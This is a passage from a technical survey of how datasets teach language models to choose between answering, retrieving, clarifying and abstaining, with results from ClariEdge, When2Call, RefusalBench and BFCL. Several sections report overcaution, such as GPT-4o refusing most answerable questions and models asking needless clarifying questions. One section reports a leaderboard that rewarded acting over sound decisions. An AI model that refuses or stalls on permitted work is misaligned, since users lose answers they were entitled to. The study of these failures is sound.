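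Xie and colleagues follow AbstentionBench in counting a request for clarification as abstention, so anyone who reuses the question about Georgia should relabel it "clarify".

### Readings the model can answer

An annotator can label "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" as "clarify" because it fits two films. This label treats ambiguity as a property of the wording, which Tang and colleagues call *world ambiguity*. They contrast it with *model ambiguity*, which counts only the correct answers that a particular model can reliably give. The model should clarify if there are at least two such answers, answer if there is one and abstain if there are none.

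| What the model knows | Label from the wording | Label from the model |
|---|---|---|
| The casts of both films | Clarify | Clarify |
| Only the 1967 cast | Clarify | Answer |
| Neither cast | Clarify | Abstain |

The last row makes a good case for the model-dependent label, since asking wastes a turn if the model can't answer for either film.

To find the correct label for each model, Tang and colleagues used AmbigQA, which comes with a rewritten question for each reading. The model answered every rewrite ten times, and a reading counted as known if at least nine replies gave the reference answer. The method needs someone to have written out all the readings in advance, so they also developed one that doesn't, called CircleClar:

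1. Ask the model six times to list every plausible answer, and merge the lists.
2. For each candidate, have the model write a more specific question to which that candidate would be the only answer.
3. Have the model answer each specific question ten times.
4. Keep the candidate if it is the most common reply and appears at least six times.

For "Scarlett Johansson", the specific question might be "Who voiced the snake in the 2016 film The Jungle Book?" If the model usually replies "Scarlett Johansson", the candidate stays. The model is less likely to reply with a candidate that it made up.

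They compared the method with three others. ICE, an earlier method, generates clarifications and answers them. Another samples 50 direct answers, and the simplest asks once for a list of answers. The F1 scores below compare the answers each method found with those the model could reliably give. The test used 100 ambiguous questions, most of them from AmbigQA, and the researchers had checked each question's readings and answers by hand.

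| Method | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CircleClar | 74.1 | 68.9 |
| ICE | 63.9 | 77.9 |
| One list | 59.4 | 68.5 |
| 50 samples | 55.5 | 61.8 |

CircleClar was clearly better on the smaller model. On GPT-5.5, it did no better than asking once for a list, and ICE beat both. The researchers chose ICE's cut-off separately for each model and dataset to maximise this score, which gave it some advantage. Across four models and three datasets, one of them about database queries, CircleClar had the best score in seven of twelve comparisons.

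CircleClar also did best overall at choosing among answering, clarifying and abstaining. Telling the model the rule and letting it choose for itself brought little consistent improvement over a generic instruction. But the comparison favoured CircleClar, because the correct labels came from asking a specific question ten times and checking whether the same answer came back, which is also how CircleClar makes its decision. A method that recognised ambiguity in some other way would lose points whenever it disagreed with that test.

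The rule has a gap in the middle row of the table. A model may know that there are two films but know only the 1967 cast. Under the rule, it should answer "Sterling Holloway", which is wrong for a user who meant the 2016 film. It could instead search for the 2016 cast or say which film its answer refers to. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their count excludes readings a model recognises but can't answer. "Answer" is a safe label only if the model doesn't know about the other reading, or if that reading is unlikely. A model that doesn't know about the other reading may still give the wrong answer, but it could not have done better.

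### Letting the model read its own samples

Baan and colleagues replaced the counting with a second prompt. Their method, Belief-Augmented Generation, samples ten replies to a question and shows them all to the same model, which decides what to do. It should answer if the replies agree, ask for clarification if they address different readings of the question, and abstain if they contradict each other on the facts. The method needs no training or reference answers. An optional second round repeats the process after the user replies to a clarifying question.

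Six models answered 1,832 questions from AmbigQA, with another LLM playing the user. Without special instructions, the models asked for clarification or abstained on only 3% of questions. With two rounds of the method, the best prompt for each model raised accuracy by an average of 18.5 points. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, accuracy rose from 33.1% to 60.2%.

These accuracies exclude questions on which the model abstained. Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 questions right. If it abstains on 50, including 45 it would have got wrong, it answers 35 of the remaining 50 correctly. Its accuracy rises from 40% to 70%, but the user gets five fewer correct answers. For the Qwen models, abstaining accounted for most of the gain.

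The method was good at finding questions the model couldn't answer. Qwen3-14B's ordinary replies were right on 68.5% of the questions it chose to answer and 12.2% of those on which it abstained. The method was much worse at telling whether to abstain or clarify. The questions that the models chose to clarify were only 2 to 10 percentage points more likely to be ambiguous than those they answered directly. Of the questions Gemini 2.5 Flash chose to clarify, 76.7% were ambiguous when it didn't see its samples, compared with 63.9% when it did.

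One reason is that the models' own mistakes led them to see ambiguity that wasn't there. If the ten replies named several actors for one role, a model might assume there had been several film adaptations and ask which one the user meant. Baan and colleagues suggest using the method to create training data, but such a dataset would teach a model to ask about films that don't exist. Developers would first have to check the clarify examples against the real readings of each question.

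### How K2-Horizon's abstention data was made

The developers of *K2-Horizon* decided whether a question was answerable before they sampled any replies to it. They built the data in four steps:

1. A program collected passages from openly licensed public sources and recorded where and when it found each one.
2. An LLM wrote six question-and-answer pairs from each passage, with a supporting quotation for every answer. Filters rejected questions that gave away the answer, depended on unstated context or used phrases such as "according to the passage". The LLM could rewrite a rejected question twice. Further checks confirmed that the passage supported the answer and removed near-duplicates.
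3. An LLM reviewed each question along with its answer, evidence and source. It kept answers to general facts and clearly dated events. It replaced an answer with "I don't know" if it depended on a particular source, such as a product's calorie count, or on an unstated date, such as a current statistic. The original answer stayed in the record as metadata.
4. A model attempted each question four times under a prompt that allowed it to abstain. The developers kept fully correct answers and abstentions, and discarded wrong and partly correct answers.

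The review in step 3 produces a fixed label, but the attempts in step 4 depend on the model, so one question can supply examples of both answering and abstaining. If a model answers correctly twice, abstains once and answers incorrectly once, the dataset gains two answers and one abstention. The developers chose this approach to show the model both valid responses.

Because the filter discards wrong answers, a question disappears from the data if the model never abstains and gets it wrong all four times, even though the model needs to learn to abstain on such questions. If the model is right 30% of the time and never abstains, there is a 76% chance that at least one correct answer survives. The data then contains an example of answering and none of abstaining, on a question the model usually gets wrong. Developers could count the discarded attempts and add an abstention example whenever the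 share of correct answers is too low.

The label "I don't know" also covers several of the four actions. A model with a search tool could look up a product's calories, and a model could ask a user which country's regulation they mean. The preserved answers and source details would help someone relabel these questions as "retrieve" or "clarify".

### When labels go stale

A new version of the model may know things the old one didn't, so the "answer" and "retrieve" labels need rechecking. Fine-tuning on the dataset can have the same effect, as the work on MMLU showed. Developers should repeat the quiz after training, with a prompt that requires an answer. Otherwise a model that has learned to say "I don't know" will appear to have forgotten facts it still knows.

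Reference answers and labels also go out of date as the world changes. The data from Xie and colleagues pairs the question about the 2030 World Cup with an answerable one, "Where was the last world cup held?", whose reference answer is "Qatar". That answer was correct until the 2026 tournament in Canada, Mexico and the United States. The question about 2030 will become answerable in four years.

An outdated reference answer can also corrupt the table for the retrieve label. A model that answers "Qatar" from memory is marked correct, while the same model with current documents names the new hosts and is marked wrong. The question is then counted in the top-right cell as a case where documents do harm, and the dataset teaches the model not to search for the kind of fact it should look up. People should therefore check the questions in that cell by hand, especially those containing words such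 as "last", "current" or "latest".

Labels can also depend on the date of the document collection. Xie and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2025. Across six models, the older copy lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 0.3 points and abstention by 2.3. This suggests that few of their questions concerned recent events. The effect would probably be larger for a company whose handbook changes every January. Each record should therefore also include the date of the document collection, and time-sensitive questions should have an expiry date.

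### Choosing between fixed and model-dependent labels

Fixed labels take less computation to produce and are easier to share. Labelling 5,000 questions for one model by sampling ten replies with documents and ten without takes 100,000 replies, and each additional model requires another 100,000. Fixed labels also let developers compare models using the same answer key. With model-dependent labels, each model has its own key, so a model that can't answer any of the questions could score 100% by abstaining on all of them. A test with model-dependent labels should therefore also report how many questions the model answered correctly.

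A fixed label can be wrong for the model being trained. Labelling a question "answer" when the model doesn't know the fact rewards it for stating something it can't support, and labelling it "I don't know" when the model does know teaches it to withhold a correct answer. Baidya's rule of answering only from retrieved documents avoids the problem, but it would make a general assistant search even for facts it already knows, such as the capital of France.

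Most datasets can use both fixed labels and labels based on sampled replies. A fixed label works when the right action is the same for any competent model, because the documents contain the answer, only the user has the missing fact, or no source exists. Sampling is worthwhile when the model might answer from memory, or when the label depends on whether the model knows enough for a clarifying question to be useful. For those records, developers should store the number of correct replies with and without documents beside the label, as with the other estimates. The counts also show which labels rested on a single reply.

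## Negative examples and near misses

Even if its labels are correct, a dataset needs both examples where an action is right and examples where it is wrong. The latter are called *negative examples* for that action. A negative example is a *hard negative* if it closely resembles an example where the action would be right, and an easy one if it doesn't.

Each action needs its own negatives because different things tempt a model into each mistake. Here is an easy and a hard one for each, using the company assistant again, with the correct action in brackets:

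| Action | Easy negative | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | "What did I spend on travel last month?", with no expense records in the context and a tool that can open them (retrieve) | "How much parental leave do I get in Portugal?", with last year's handbook page in the context and this year's within reach of the search tool (retrieve) |
| Retrieve | "Make this sentence shorter" (answer) | The same leave question, with a search tool available but this year's page already in the context (answer) |
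| Clarify | "What does VAT stand for?" (answer) | "How much leave does this office get?", with the page in the context, after the employee has said that she works in Lisbon (answer) |
| Abstain | "What is 15% of 240?" (answer) | The leave question, with a page that gives "24 weeks" in one paragraph and "about five and a half months" in another (answer) |

An example labelled with one action is a negative for the other three, so any dataset with all four labels contains plenty of negatives. Most of them will be easy unless someone deliberately writes hard ones. A near miss is a question that looks as if it needs one action but actually needs another, so four actions give twelve kinds. Each kind corresponds to an off-diagonal cell of a confusion matrix, so the matrix shows developers which near misses to write. For example, if a model answers more than half of the questions that need clarification,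 its training data should include more questions that look answerable but need clarification. The counts in the matrix should come from the validation set, not the held-out test set.

### What happens without negatives

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 ambiguous questions, writes a good clarifying question for each and fine-tunes a model on the result. Because every target response is a question, the model can make them all more probable by learning to ask a question whatever the prompt contains, and no example in the set would train it not to.

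A test built in the same way won't reveal the problem. On 100 ambiguous questions, a model that always asks for clarification has perfect precision and recall for "clarify". Adding 100 clear questions to the test lowers the model's precision to 50%.

Easy negatives stop a model from asking for clarification every time, but it can still learn a crude rule. If the ambiguous questions contain phrases such as "this card" and the clear ones are about the capital of France, the model can do well by asking whenever it sees the word "this". An example in which the conversation mentions only one card before the user asks about "this card" penalises that rule, because the question is clear.

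### ClariEdge

In *A Small Model Asks Better*, He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026) describe ClariEdge, an IBM dataset they built around such cases. Each example is a conversation, usually with several turns, and about half also include retrieved documents. The model has to decide whether the user's last message is clear and, if it isn't, write a clarifying question. The conversations cover Wikipedia topics, technical documentation, finance and government.

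| Class | Training | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 967 | 104 | 1,071 |
| Easy negative | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Hard negative | 742 | 79 | 821 |
| Total | 3,509 | 383 | 3,892 |

The easy negatives are clear questions sampled from existing conversations. Annotators wrote some of the ambiguous examples. They received lists, such as the names of several parks, and wrote questions that could apply to any item ("What are the park's opening hours?"). A program added each question to the end of an existing conversation, and the researchers removed cases in which earlier turns showed which park the user meant.

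The hard negatives began as failed attempts to write ambiguous questions. He and colleagues gave an LLM, Mistral-Large-3, 793 conversations that each mentioned several things of the same type, and told it to add a final question that could refer to more than one of them. For another 228 longer conversations, they also told it to reason step by step and check its work. The researchers then read every question, put the truly ambiguous ones in the ambiguous class, and kept those whose meaning was clear from the conversation as hard negatives.

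"Did he have a significant impact on the movement?" passed when it followed a discussion of Dada and its artists. "What are their capabilities?" failed because the assistant had just been describing bots, so "their" could only mean the bots. Other failures included "Which one has the best battery life?", which calls for a comparison of every product already mentioned, and one-word messages such as "Price?", which refer to all of them.

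This is an efficient way to find near misses, since a fairly strong model has already mistaken each one for a positive example. Both labels also come from the same source, so the writing style of the generated questions reveals less about the label. But the method depends on careful human review, and the labels are sometimes hard to tell apart. In a check of 80 labels, the two annotators disagreed on four, all of them hard negatives.

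### Opposite biases

He and colleagues fine-tuned small models with LoRA, a cheap method that trains a few added parameters and leaves the original ones alone. They compared the results with models that received only written instructions. These are the percentages of correct decisions for four of the systems:

| Model | Ambiguous | Easy negatives | Hard negatives | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
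| Granite-4.1-3B, fine-tuned | 91.3 | 99.5 | 96.2 | 96.6 |
| Granite-4.1-3B, instructions only | 26.9 | 88.0 | 55.7 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 48.1 | 90.5 | 92.4 | 79.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, instructions only | 93.3 | 72.5 | 48.1 | 73.1 |

The two OpenAI models have opposite biases. GPT-5.6 Sol, from 2026, recognised nearly all the ambiguous questions but also asked for clarification on about half the hard negatives. GPT-4o, from 2024, rarely asked for clarification unnecessarily but failed to ask on about half the questions that needed it.

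GPT-4o has a higher overall score than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this comparison is misleading because 279 of the 383 test examples are clear. A model that never asked for clarification would score 72.8%, almost as high as GPT-5.6 Sol. If ambiguous and clear questions count equally, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 79% and GPT-4o scores 70%.

Some of the fine-tuned model's advantage probably comes from learning this dataset's conventions. The dataset counts "What's the cancellation policy?" as clear after a discussion of several options because the question concerns all of them, though a sensible assistant might still ask which one the user meant. The instructions didn't include borderline cases like this, while the fine-tuned model had trained on 742 of them.

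### Removing the hard negatives

To find out how much the hard negatives mattered, He and colleagues trained another small model, Granite-4.0-micro, with and without them:

| Training set | Ambiguous | Easy negatives | Hard negatives | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 84.6% | 98.5% | 87.3% | 92.4% |
| No hard negatives | 97.1% | 97.5% | 35.4% | 84.6% |

When trained without hard negatives, the model asked for clarification on almost anything that looked ambiguous. It identified 13 more of the ambiguous questions but got 41 more of the hard negatives wrong. The share of its clarifying questions that were needed fell from 87% to 64%.

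Accuracy on the easy negatives hardly changed, so anyone comparing the models on a test without hard negatives would have chosen the wrong one. On the ambiguous and easy questions alone, the model trained without hard negatives scores 97.4% and the model trained on all the examples scores 93.8%.

Training on hard negatives also made the model miss more questions that needed clarification. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the penalties. Under the utility values used earlier, answering an ambiguous question immediately is worth −0.6 and asking for clarification is worth 0.6, so each miss loses 1.2, while a needless clarifying question loses only 0.2. On this test, training on hard negatives added 13 misses, losing 13 × 1.2 = 15.6, and avoided 43 needless clarifying questions, including two on easy negatives, saving 43 × 0.2 = 8.6. By that measure, the model trained without hard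 negatives is better. The result reverses if the penalty for asking exceeds about 0.33, or if ambiguous questions are half as common as in the test. Developers who include hard negatives should therefore check the misses as well as the needless questions.

Removing the 742 hard negatives also shrank the training set by 21% and raised the share of ambiguous examples from 28% to 35%, and either change might have affected the model. Replacing the hard negatives with 742 easy ones would have been a better comparison. Still, if the model had become more likely to ask in general, its accuracy on the easy negatives should have fallen too, and it fell by only one point.

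The test's 79 hard negatives are enough to establish a drop as large as this one, since the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 78–93% and 26–46%. They are too few to separate good systems, because GPT-4o's 92.4% and the best fine-tuned model's 96.2% differ by only three questions. A further evaluation on banking and telecoms added 147 hard negatives. The fine-tuned Granite-4.0-micro got 93.1% of the banking ones and 89.3% of the telecoms ones right, compared with 29.2% and 38.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The topics were new, but the researchers made the questions by the same procedure, so the near misses were probably of familiar kinds.

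All the hard negatives are in the half of the dataset without retrieved documents. The fine-tuned Granite-4.1-3B scored 100% on the other half, mostly because that half has no difficult cases. A hard negative with documents might include a handbook page listing forty countries and an employee who mentioned Lisbon three messages earlier.

Some of the ambiguous examples with documents also need a different label under the convention for mixed replies. In one, a user asks whether the language descended from Common Brittonic is still spoken. The reference response explains the status of Welsh, Breton and Cornish and then asks which one the user meant. The response counts as an answer because it gives the user the information.

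### Three examples from one tool call

When2Call, the dataset by Ross and colleagues, applies the same idea to tools. Its test questions come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which measures whether models call tools correctly, and its training questions come from a similar collection called APIGen. An LLM first removed questions that a model could answer without a tool. Each remaining question then supplied up to three examples. Suppose the tool gives a weather forecast and requires a city and a date:

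| Step | Question | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the question | "Will it rain in Lisbon on 12 March?" | Call the tool |
| Drop a required value | "Will it rain on 12 March?" | Ask for the city |
| Write a related question that the tool can't answer | "How high will the tide be in Lisbon on 12 March?" | Say that it can't answer |

These responses correspond to retrieve, clarify and abstain. For the middle row, a program read the tool's specification and chose which value to drop, and the LLM only rewrote the sentence. The researchers found that this division of work improved the questions. They skipped tools with only one required value, because dropping it would leave an empty question such as "What is the current stock price?"

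Dropping a value from a question was more reliable than writing a new question meant to be unanswerable. In a manual check of 50 questions of each kind, none of the questions with a dropped value were faulty, but nine of the new ones were. Three of those nine could be partly answered without any tool. The paper gives the overall share of sound questions as 92% in one place and 82% in another, but nine faults in 100 questions would make it 91%.

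The related questions are harder than the negatives in BFCL's own "irrelevance" category, which often pairs a question with an unrelated tool. xLAM 7B scored 79.8% in that category but had a macro F1 of only 31.5 on When2Call. The results differ partly because When2Call also requires the right alternative to a tool call, while the irrelevance category only checks that the model doesn't make one.

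Ross and colleagues trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters using either ordinary fine-tuning on the correct responses or *preference optimisation*, in which each training example pairs a correct response with a wrong one and the model learns to favour the correct one. The baseline models had trained only on existing tool-calling data.

| Model and training | When2Call macro F1 | Ordinary tool calls | Irrelevance |
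|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, baseline | 29.7 | 57.9% | 41.1% |
| 4B, fine-tuned | 48.1 | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| 4B, preference optimisation | 51.0 | 54.0% | 77.4% |
| 8B, baseline | 31.9 | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| 8B, fine-tuned | 49.4 | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| 8B, preference optimisation | 52.4 | 62.5% | 78.1% |

Fine-tuning taught both models to decline and to ask, but it lowered their scores on ordinary tool calls by 6.2 points for the 4B model and 4.7 for the 8B model. Preference optimisation recovered some of this loss in the 4B model and all of it in the 8B model.

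The 8B model's confusion matrices show that, before the new training, it chose a tool call for 97% of the When2Call questions that needed one. This fell to 88% after fine-tuning and 77% after preference optimisation, while its recall on unanswerable questions rose from 17% to 40% and then 66%. Much of the improvement in declining therefore came with more missed calls, even though the score for ordinary calls held steady.

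The scoring method may explain some of the disagreement. When2Call compared the probabilities a model gave to four prewritten responses, so a model that had learned a different way of declining could lose points for wording. When the 8B model wrote its own replies to 300 of the test questions and another LLM classified them, its macro F1 rose from 52.4 to 66.1.

When2Call can't detect needless tool calls because a direct answer is never correct in the dataset. A model could search the web for the atomic number of oxygen without lowering its score. Training on When2Call alone could even make needless calls more common, since a direct answer appears in the preference data only as the wrong response. The discarded questions about public facts and simple calculations are the negative examples needed to teach a model when not to retrieve. Developers could restore them with the label "answer",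 after checking that the model knows the answers.

### How many of each

Too many negative examples can make a model reluctant to call tools. Ross and colleagues saw this in their 4B model when they paired tools with randomly chosen, unrelated questions, and again when they added the whole When2Call training set. Their best mix for fine-tuning had two examples involving a tool call for every one in which the model asked or declined. The When2Call training set has 2,000 examples of each of its three labels, so most of the tool calls in that mix came from other datasets. The version for preference optimisation has 4,500 tool calls and 3,000 of each alternative, and they added an equal share of pairs that contrasted a correct call with a faulty one. They don't report scores for other ratios, so two to one is only a starting point for other datasets.

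The ratio matters because a model learns how common each label is as well as what distinguishes it. Suppose 10% of real questions need clarification, but half the training examples do. The odds that a question needs clarification are nine times higher in training (1 to 1) than in real use (1 to 9). If a question has a 25% chance of needing clarification in real use, or odds of 1 to 3, a model that had learned the training set perfectly would put the odds at 3 to 1, a 75% chance, and ask for clarification.

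This calculation assumes that the examples within each label resemble real ones, which is not true of a dataset deliberately filled with near misses. The direction of the error is still predictable, with the model choosing over-represented actions too often. Developers can use a balanced set so that the model sees enough of the rare actions, then tune the mix on a validation set with realistic proportions. When they add hard negatives, it is safer to remove the same number of easy ones with the same label, which keeps the label proportions unchanged.

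### Minimal pairs

A *minimal pair* is two examples that differ in one detail and have different labels. The details they share can't predict the label, so the model has to use the one that differs. Each example is also a hard negative for the other's action. Both should have the same seed identifier so that they stay together when the data is split.

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, produce related examples in bulk by damaging questions that a model can answer. They begin with a question and a passage, then apply one of 176 instructions for introducing a flaw. The flaws fall into six categories:

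- ambiguity;
- contradiction;
- missing information;
- a false premise;
- the wrong level of detail, such as two people's salaries when the question asks for a city's average income;
- a request for an opinion that the facts can't settle.

Each category has three levels of severity. At the low level, a competent model should answer despite the flaw. At the medium and high levels, it should refuse and say what is wrong. The low-level examples are the hard negatives for "abstain", such as a passage with a trivial numerical discrepancy or a question about "banks" in a text plainly about finance.

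In one example, the original question is when the East India Company took control of India, and according to the passage, it gained a foothold there in 1611. In the altered version, the question refers only to "the company", and the passage also mentions the Dutch East India Company. Because both the question and the passage changed, the two versions aren't strictly a minimal pair. The original answer, "1611", is also doubtful because gaining a foothold isn't the same as taking control. Annotators should check seed items first, since any mistake in one passes into every example made from it.

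Four LLMs wrote the alterations, and all four had to approve each one. This rule was useful because models tend to approve their own work more often than that of other models. On one of the paper's two benchmarks, the approval rates were 91.0% and 82.1%. A human expert then accepted 93.1% of a sample from the single-passage benchmark and 88.3% of a sample from the multi-passage one. But requiring unanimous approval may have removed some of the most useful borderline cases. Only 14 examples of medium ambiguity remained in the multi-passage benchmark, compared with 186 severe false premises.

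Each benchmark has about 1,500 examples made from only 100 original questions. The single-passage benchmark uses only questions that all the leading models tested had answered correctly before the alterations, so later failures were due to the flaws.

On that benchmark, models from 2024 and 2025 tended to refuse either too often or too rarely. GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but it refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Across models, the rates of needless and missed refusals had a correlation of −0.78. GPT-4o would have scored very well on a test with only the medium and severe flaws.

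The expected action in every category is refusal, so developers who want four actions have to relabel the examples. An ambiguous question usually becomes "clarify". Missing information may become "retrieve", "clarify" or "abstain", depending on who or what could supply it. Recognising that a question is flawed isn't enough to choose the right action. On average, the models answered half of the ambiguous questions outright, correctly identified the ambiguity in 31% and attributed the problem to missing information in 13%. A model that mistakes ambiguity for missing information might search for a fact when it should ask the user which company they meant.

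### Dropping a qualifier

Removing one phrase can create a closer pair. "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" has one answer. Without "2006", the question could also refer to the 1967 film. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, made pairs like this from clear questions in AmbigQA:

1. An LLM, Kimi-K3, finds the topic of the question and the phrase that narrows it to one answer.
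2. It removes that phrase, or replaces the topic with a name shared by several well-known things.
3. A program rejects pairs whose wording has changed too much.
4. Kimi-K3 checks that the clear question has exactly one answer, that the ambiguous one has several, and that nothing else of importance differs.

In one set, 1,199 of 1,200 pairs passed. Another set replaced the subject of a question with an invented one, for example by asking who wrote a novel that doesn't exist. This changes the correct response from answering to abstaining. In that set, 767 of 1,000 pairs passed.

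The researchers wanted matched pairs because the usual alternative is to take the two classes from different datasets. The classes then also differ in topic, style and length, and a model may learn those differences instead. They were looking for patterns in a model's internal activity, so they didn't test whether fine-tuning on the pairs improves the model's choice of action.

A pass rate of almost 100% isn't strong evidence of quality when the same model writes and checks the questions. The *Casino Royale* example passed the checks even though its clear question contains the year it asks for. Dropping a phrase also always makes the ambiguous question shorter, and a model could learn to use length as a cue. Developers can counter this by including pairs in which the dropped phrase makes no difference to the answer. For example, "When did the American film *Titanic* with Leonardo DiCaprio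 come out?" is still clear without the word "American".

### Scoring both halves of a pair

Matched examples are most informative when the score covers both examples in a pair. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that one section of BFCL used matched examples but didn't score the decision they were meant to test.

That section has 800 tasks in which a scripted user makes a series of requests and the model carries them out with tools. In 400 tasks, the model has everything it needs. The other 400 are altered versions in which one turn lacks a required value or tool. By the benchmark's definition, the model should respond to that turn by asking for what is missing.

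The scoring program compares the model's calls on each turn with a reference list. When a request lacks necessary information, the list is empty and the program skips that turn. Suppose a user asks the model to buy shares but doesn't name the company. Whether the model asks which company or guesses, its score doesn't change. The script supplies the name on the next turn either way. If a cautious model then asks for confirmation instead of placing the order, it fails the whole task, because the reference list contains a call for that turn and the scripted user can't reply.

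Liu and Han matched each altered task with its original and compared the same turn in both. They kept pairs in which the requested call would change something, such as placing an order or writing a file, and excluded lookups. Their score is the average of two percentages: the share of complete requests on which the model attempted the call, and the share of incomplete requests on which it did not. A model scores 50 if it always attempts the call or always asks a question instead.

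Removing a fact from one turn doesn't always remove it from the conversation. The researchers checked 231 pairs by hand and rejected eight, including one in which the missing value had appeared earlier and another in which the "missing" user ID belonged to the account already logged in. The remaining 223 pairs gave these results for seven models, all in percentages:

| Model | Official score | Acted when complete | Held back when incomplete | Average of the two |
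|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.7 | 83.4 | 78.0 | 80.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.7 | 97.8 | 59.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 47.1 | 89.7 | 66.8 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.5 | 91.5 | 63.2 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.7 | 97.8 | 56.5 | 77.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52.0 | 92.4 | 59.2 | 75.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 22.9 | 83.4 | 52.0 | 67.7 |

The official score, which covers the altered tasks, ranks GPT-5.4 sixth, although GPT-5.4 has the highest average on the decision itself. Its lead is small, and it came first in only 78% of resamples of the data, so the middle of the ranking means little. The official scores range from 32.7 to 58.7 among models whose decisions differ by at most five points, which is better evidence that the leaderboard was measuring something other than the decision.

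Liu and Han found that adding an instruction to act, and not to ask questions or refuse, raised GPT-5.4's official score without clearly improving its decisions about when to make a call. With the instruction, the model attempted the call on 97.8% of complete requests, up from 83.4%, but held back on 65.9% of incomplete ones, down from 78.0%. The average of these two rates rose by 1.1 points, with a confidence interval from −2.5 to 4.8. The official score rose by 13.5 points on tasks with a missing value, 16.0 on tasks with a missing tool and 23.5 on the matched originals.

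The leaderboard rewarded a general readiness to keep acting, not the guesses themselves. In about 55% of the 83 tasks that changed from fail to pass, the model without the instruction had asked its question, received the information and then failed to make a call on a later turn. The researchers read ten of the 83 line by line and found none in which the model had guessed a missing value. The same readiness to keep acting made GPT-5.4 guess more often when it should have asked.

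With the opposite instruction, to ask before guessing, Gemma 4 31B held back on 70.9% of incomplete requests, up from 59.2%. It made calls on 95.1% of complete requests, down from 97.8%, so the average of the two rates rose by 4.5 points. Its official score rose by only 0.5 points on tasks with a missing value, and it fell by 5.0 points on tasks with a missing tool and also fell on both kinds of complete task, so a developer tuning a model to this leaderboard would have discarded the better prompt.

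Examples made by removing a fact already have an original to compare them with, so this kind of score takes little extra work to add. Li and colleagues used a stricter version for their apartment tasks, counting a pair only if the model got both halves right. Under that version, a model that always takes the same action scores 0 instead of 50, and one that chooses between the two actions by coin toss scores 25.

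## Ambiguous questions and disputed labels

A matched pair can only test a model's judgement if each half has one correct label, and competent annotators don't always agree on one. People use the word "ambiguous" both for a question with several readings and for an example that annotators label differently. Calling the second problem a *disputed label* keeps the two apart, because either can occur without the other:

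| | Annotators agree | Annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **One reading** | "What does VAT stand for?" | "Can I take my parental leave in two parts?", when the handbook says that employees normally take it in one block but a manager may approve other arrangements |
| **Several readings** | "When does this course start?", after the assistant has described two courses | "Who is our main competitor?", when the company sells both drinks and snacks |

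The question about splitting leave is clear, but annotators would disagree about how to respond. Some would answer "Normally not, but your manager can approve it", while others would say that the handbook doesn't settle the matter and send the employee to her manager. The question about the course has two readings, but everyone agrees that the assistant should ask which course she means. With the competitor question, one annotator would ask which market she has in mind and another would name the main rival in each.

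### What counts as ambiguous

*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) calls a question ambiguous if Wikipedia supports several distinct and equally plausible answers. One of its examples asks when the first Harry Potter film came out. The film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November, so the question has two answers, though few people would guess that from the wording. By this standard, 51% of the development questions, 56% of the test questions and 47% of the training questions are ambiguous. The training figure is presumably lower because only one person annotated each question and missed some answers, so a question's label depends partly on how thoroughly annotators searched.

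The task in AmbigQA is to list every answer to a question, with a rewritten question for each. Min and colleagues preferred this to prolonging the conversation with a clarifying question. The dataset has no "clarify" label, so anyone who treats "ambiguous" as "clarify" is adding a judgement that its annotators didn't make. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) later supplied 5,653 ambiguous questions, each with a clarifying question.

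He and colleagues, who built ClariEdge, object that many AmbigQA questions don't need clarification because one reply can contain all the answers. Their example is "Who took control of the Italian government in 1922?" AmbigQA labels it ambiguous because "Benito Mussolini" and "the Fascists" are both correct, but one sentence can mention both. Zhang and Choi's manual analysis supports the objection. In 44% of the AmbigQA ambiguities they examined, the question simply had several valid answers, such as the years in which West Germany won the World Cup. In another 48%, a name or word could refer to more than one thing. "Friday Night Lights", for example, could mean the film, the book or the television series. A combined reply can often cover these too if the list is short. The same objection applies to ClariEdge's own question about Common Brittonic.

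*CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) defines ambiguity much more broadly. Its roughly 12,000 queries include ambiguous names and pronouns, missing details such as a date or a place, contradictory instructions, and things unfamiliar to the model. Every ambiguous query comes with a clarifying question. A clarifying question is a doubtful response to "Find the price of Samsung Chromecast", one of its examples of an unfamiliar product, because a model with a search tool could check whether the product exists. For "Suggest me some gifts for my mother", a model could ask about her tastes or offer a varied list. CLAMBER also takes many queries from AmbigQA and counts those with several answers as ambiguous, so the objection by He and colleagues applies here too.

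A question can have many good answers without being ambiguous. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates such open questions from two kinds of ambiguous ones. The first kind is ambiguous from the wording, such as "Who won?", and the only sensible clarifying question is a general request for more detail. The second kind, such as the Harry Potter question, seems clear to anyone who doesn't know the facts, and a good clarifying question names the alternatives. Annotators who work from the wording alone will miss the second kind.

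*INSCIT* (Wu, Parish and colleagues, 2022) gave workers no fixed definition of ambiguity and let them decide how to reply. In a sample of 100 clarifying questions, 86% arose because the answer was too long or there were too many answers, and only 13% because a name was ambiguous. Asked whether the War of 1812 had long-term consequences, one worker replied that there were many and offered a choice of countries. The question had only one reading, but the worker wanted to keep the reply manageable.

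| Dataset | What leads to the label | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Several distinct answers in Wikipedia | Every answer, each with a more specific question |
| CLAMBER | Several meanings, missing details, contradictions or unfamiliar things | A clarifying question |
| INSCIT | A worker's decision after searching | Whatever the worker chose |
| ClariEdge | Several candidates for what the user means, in the conversation or documents | A clarifying question, sometimes with brief answers |

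### How INSCIT's annotators chose

INSCIT contains 805 conversations between people, built one turn at a time:

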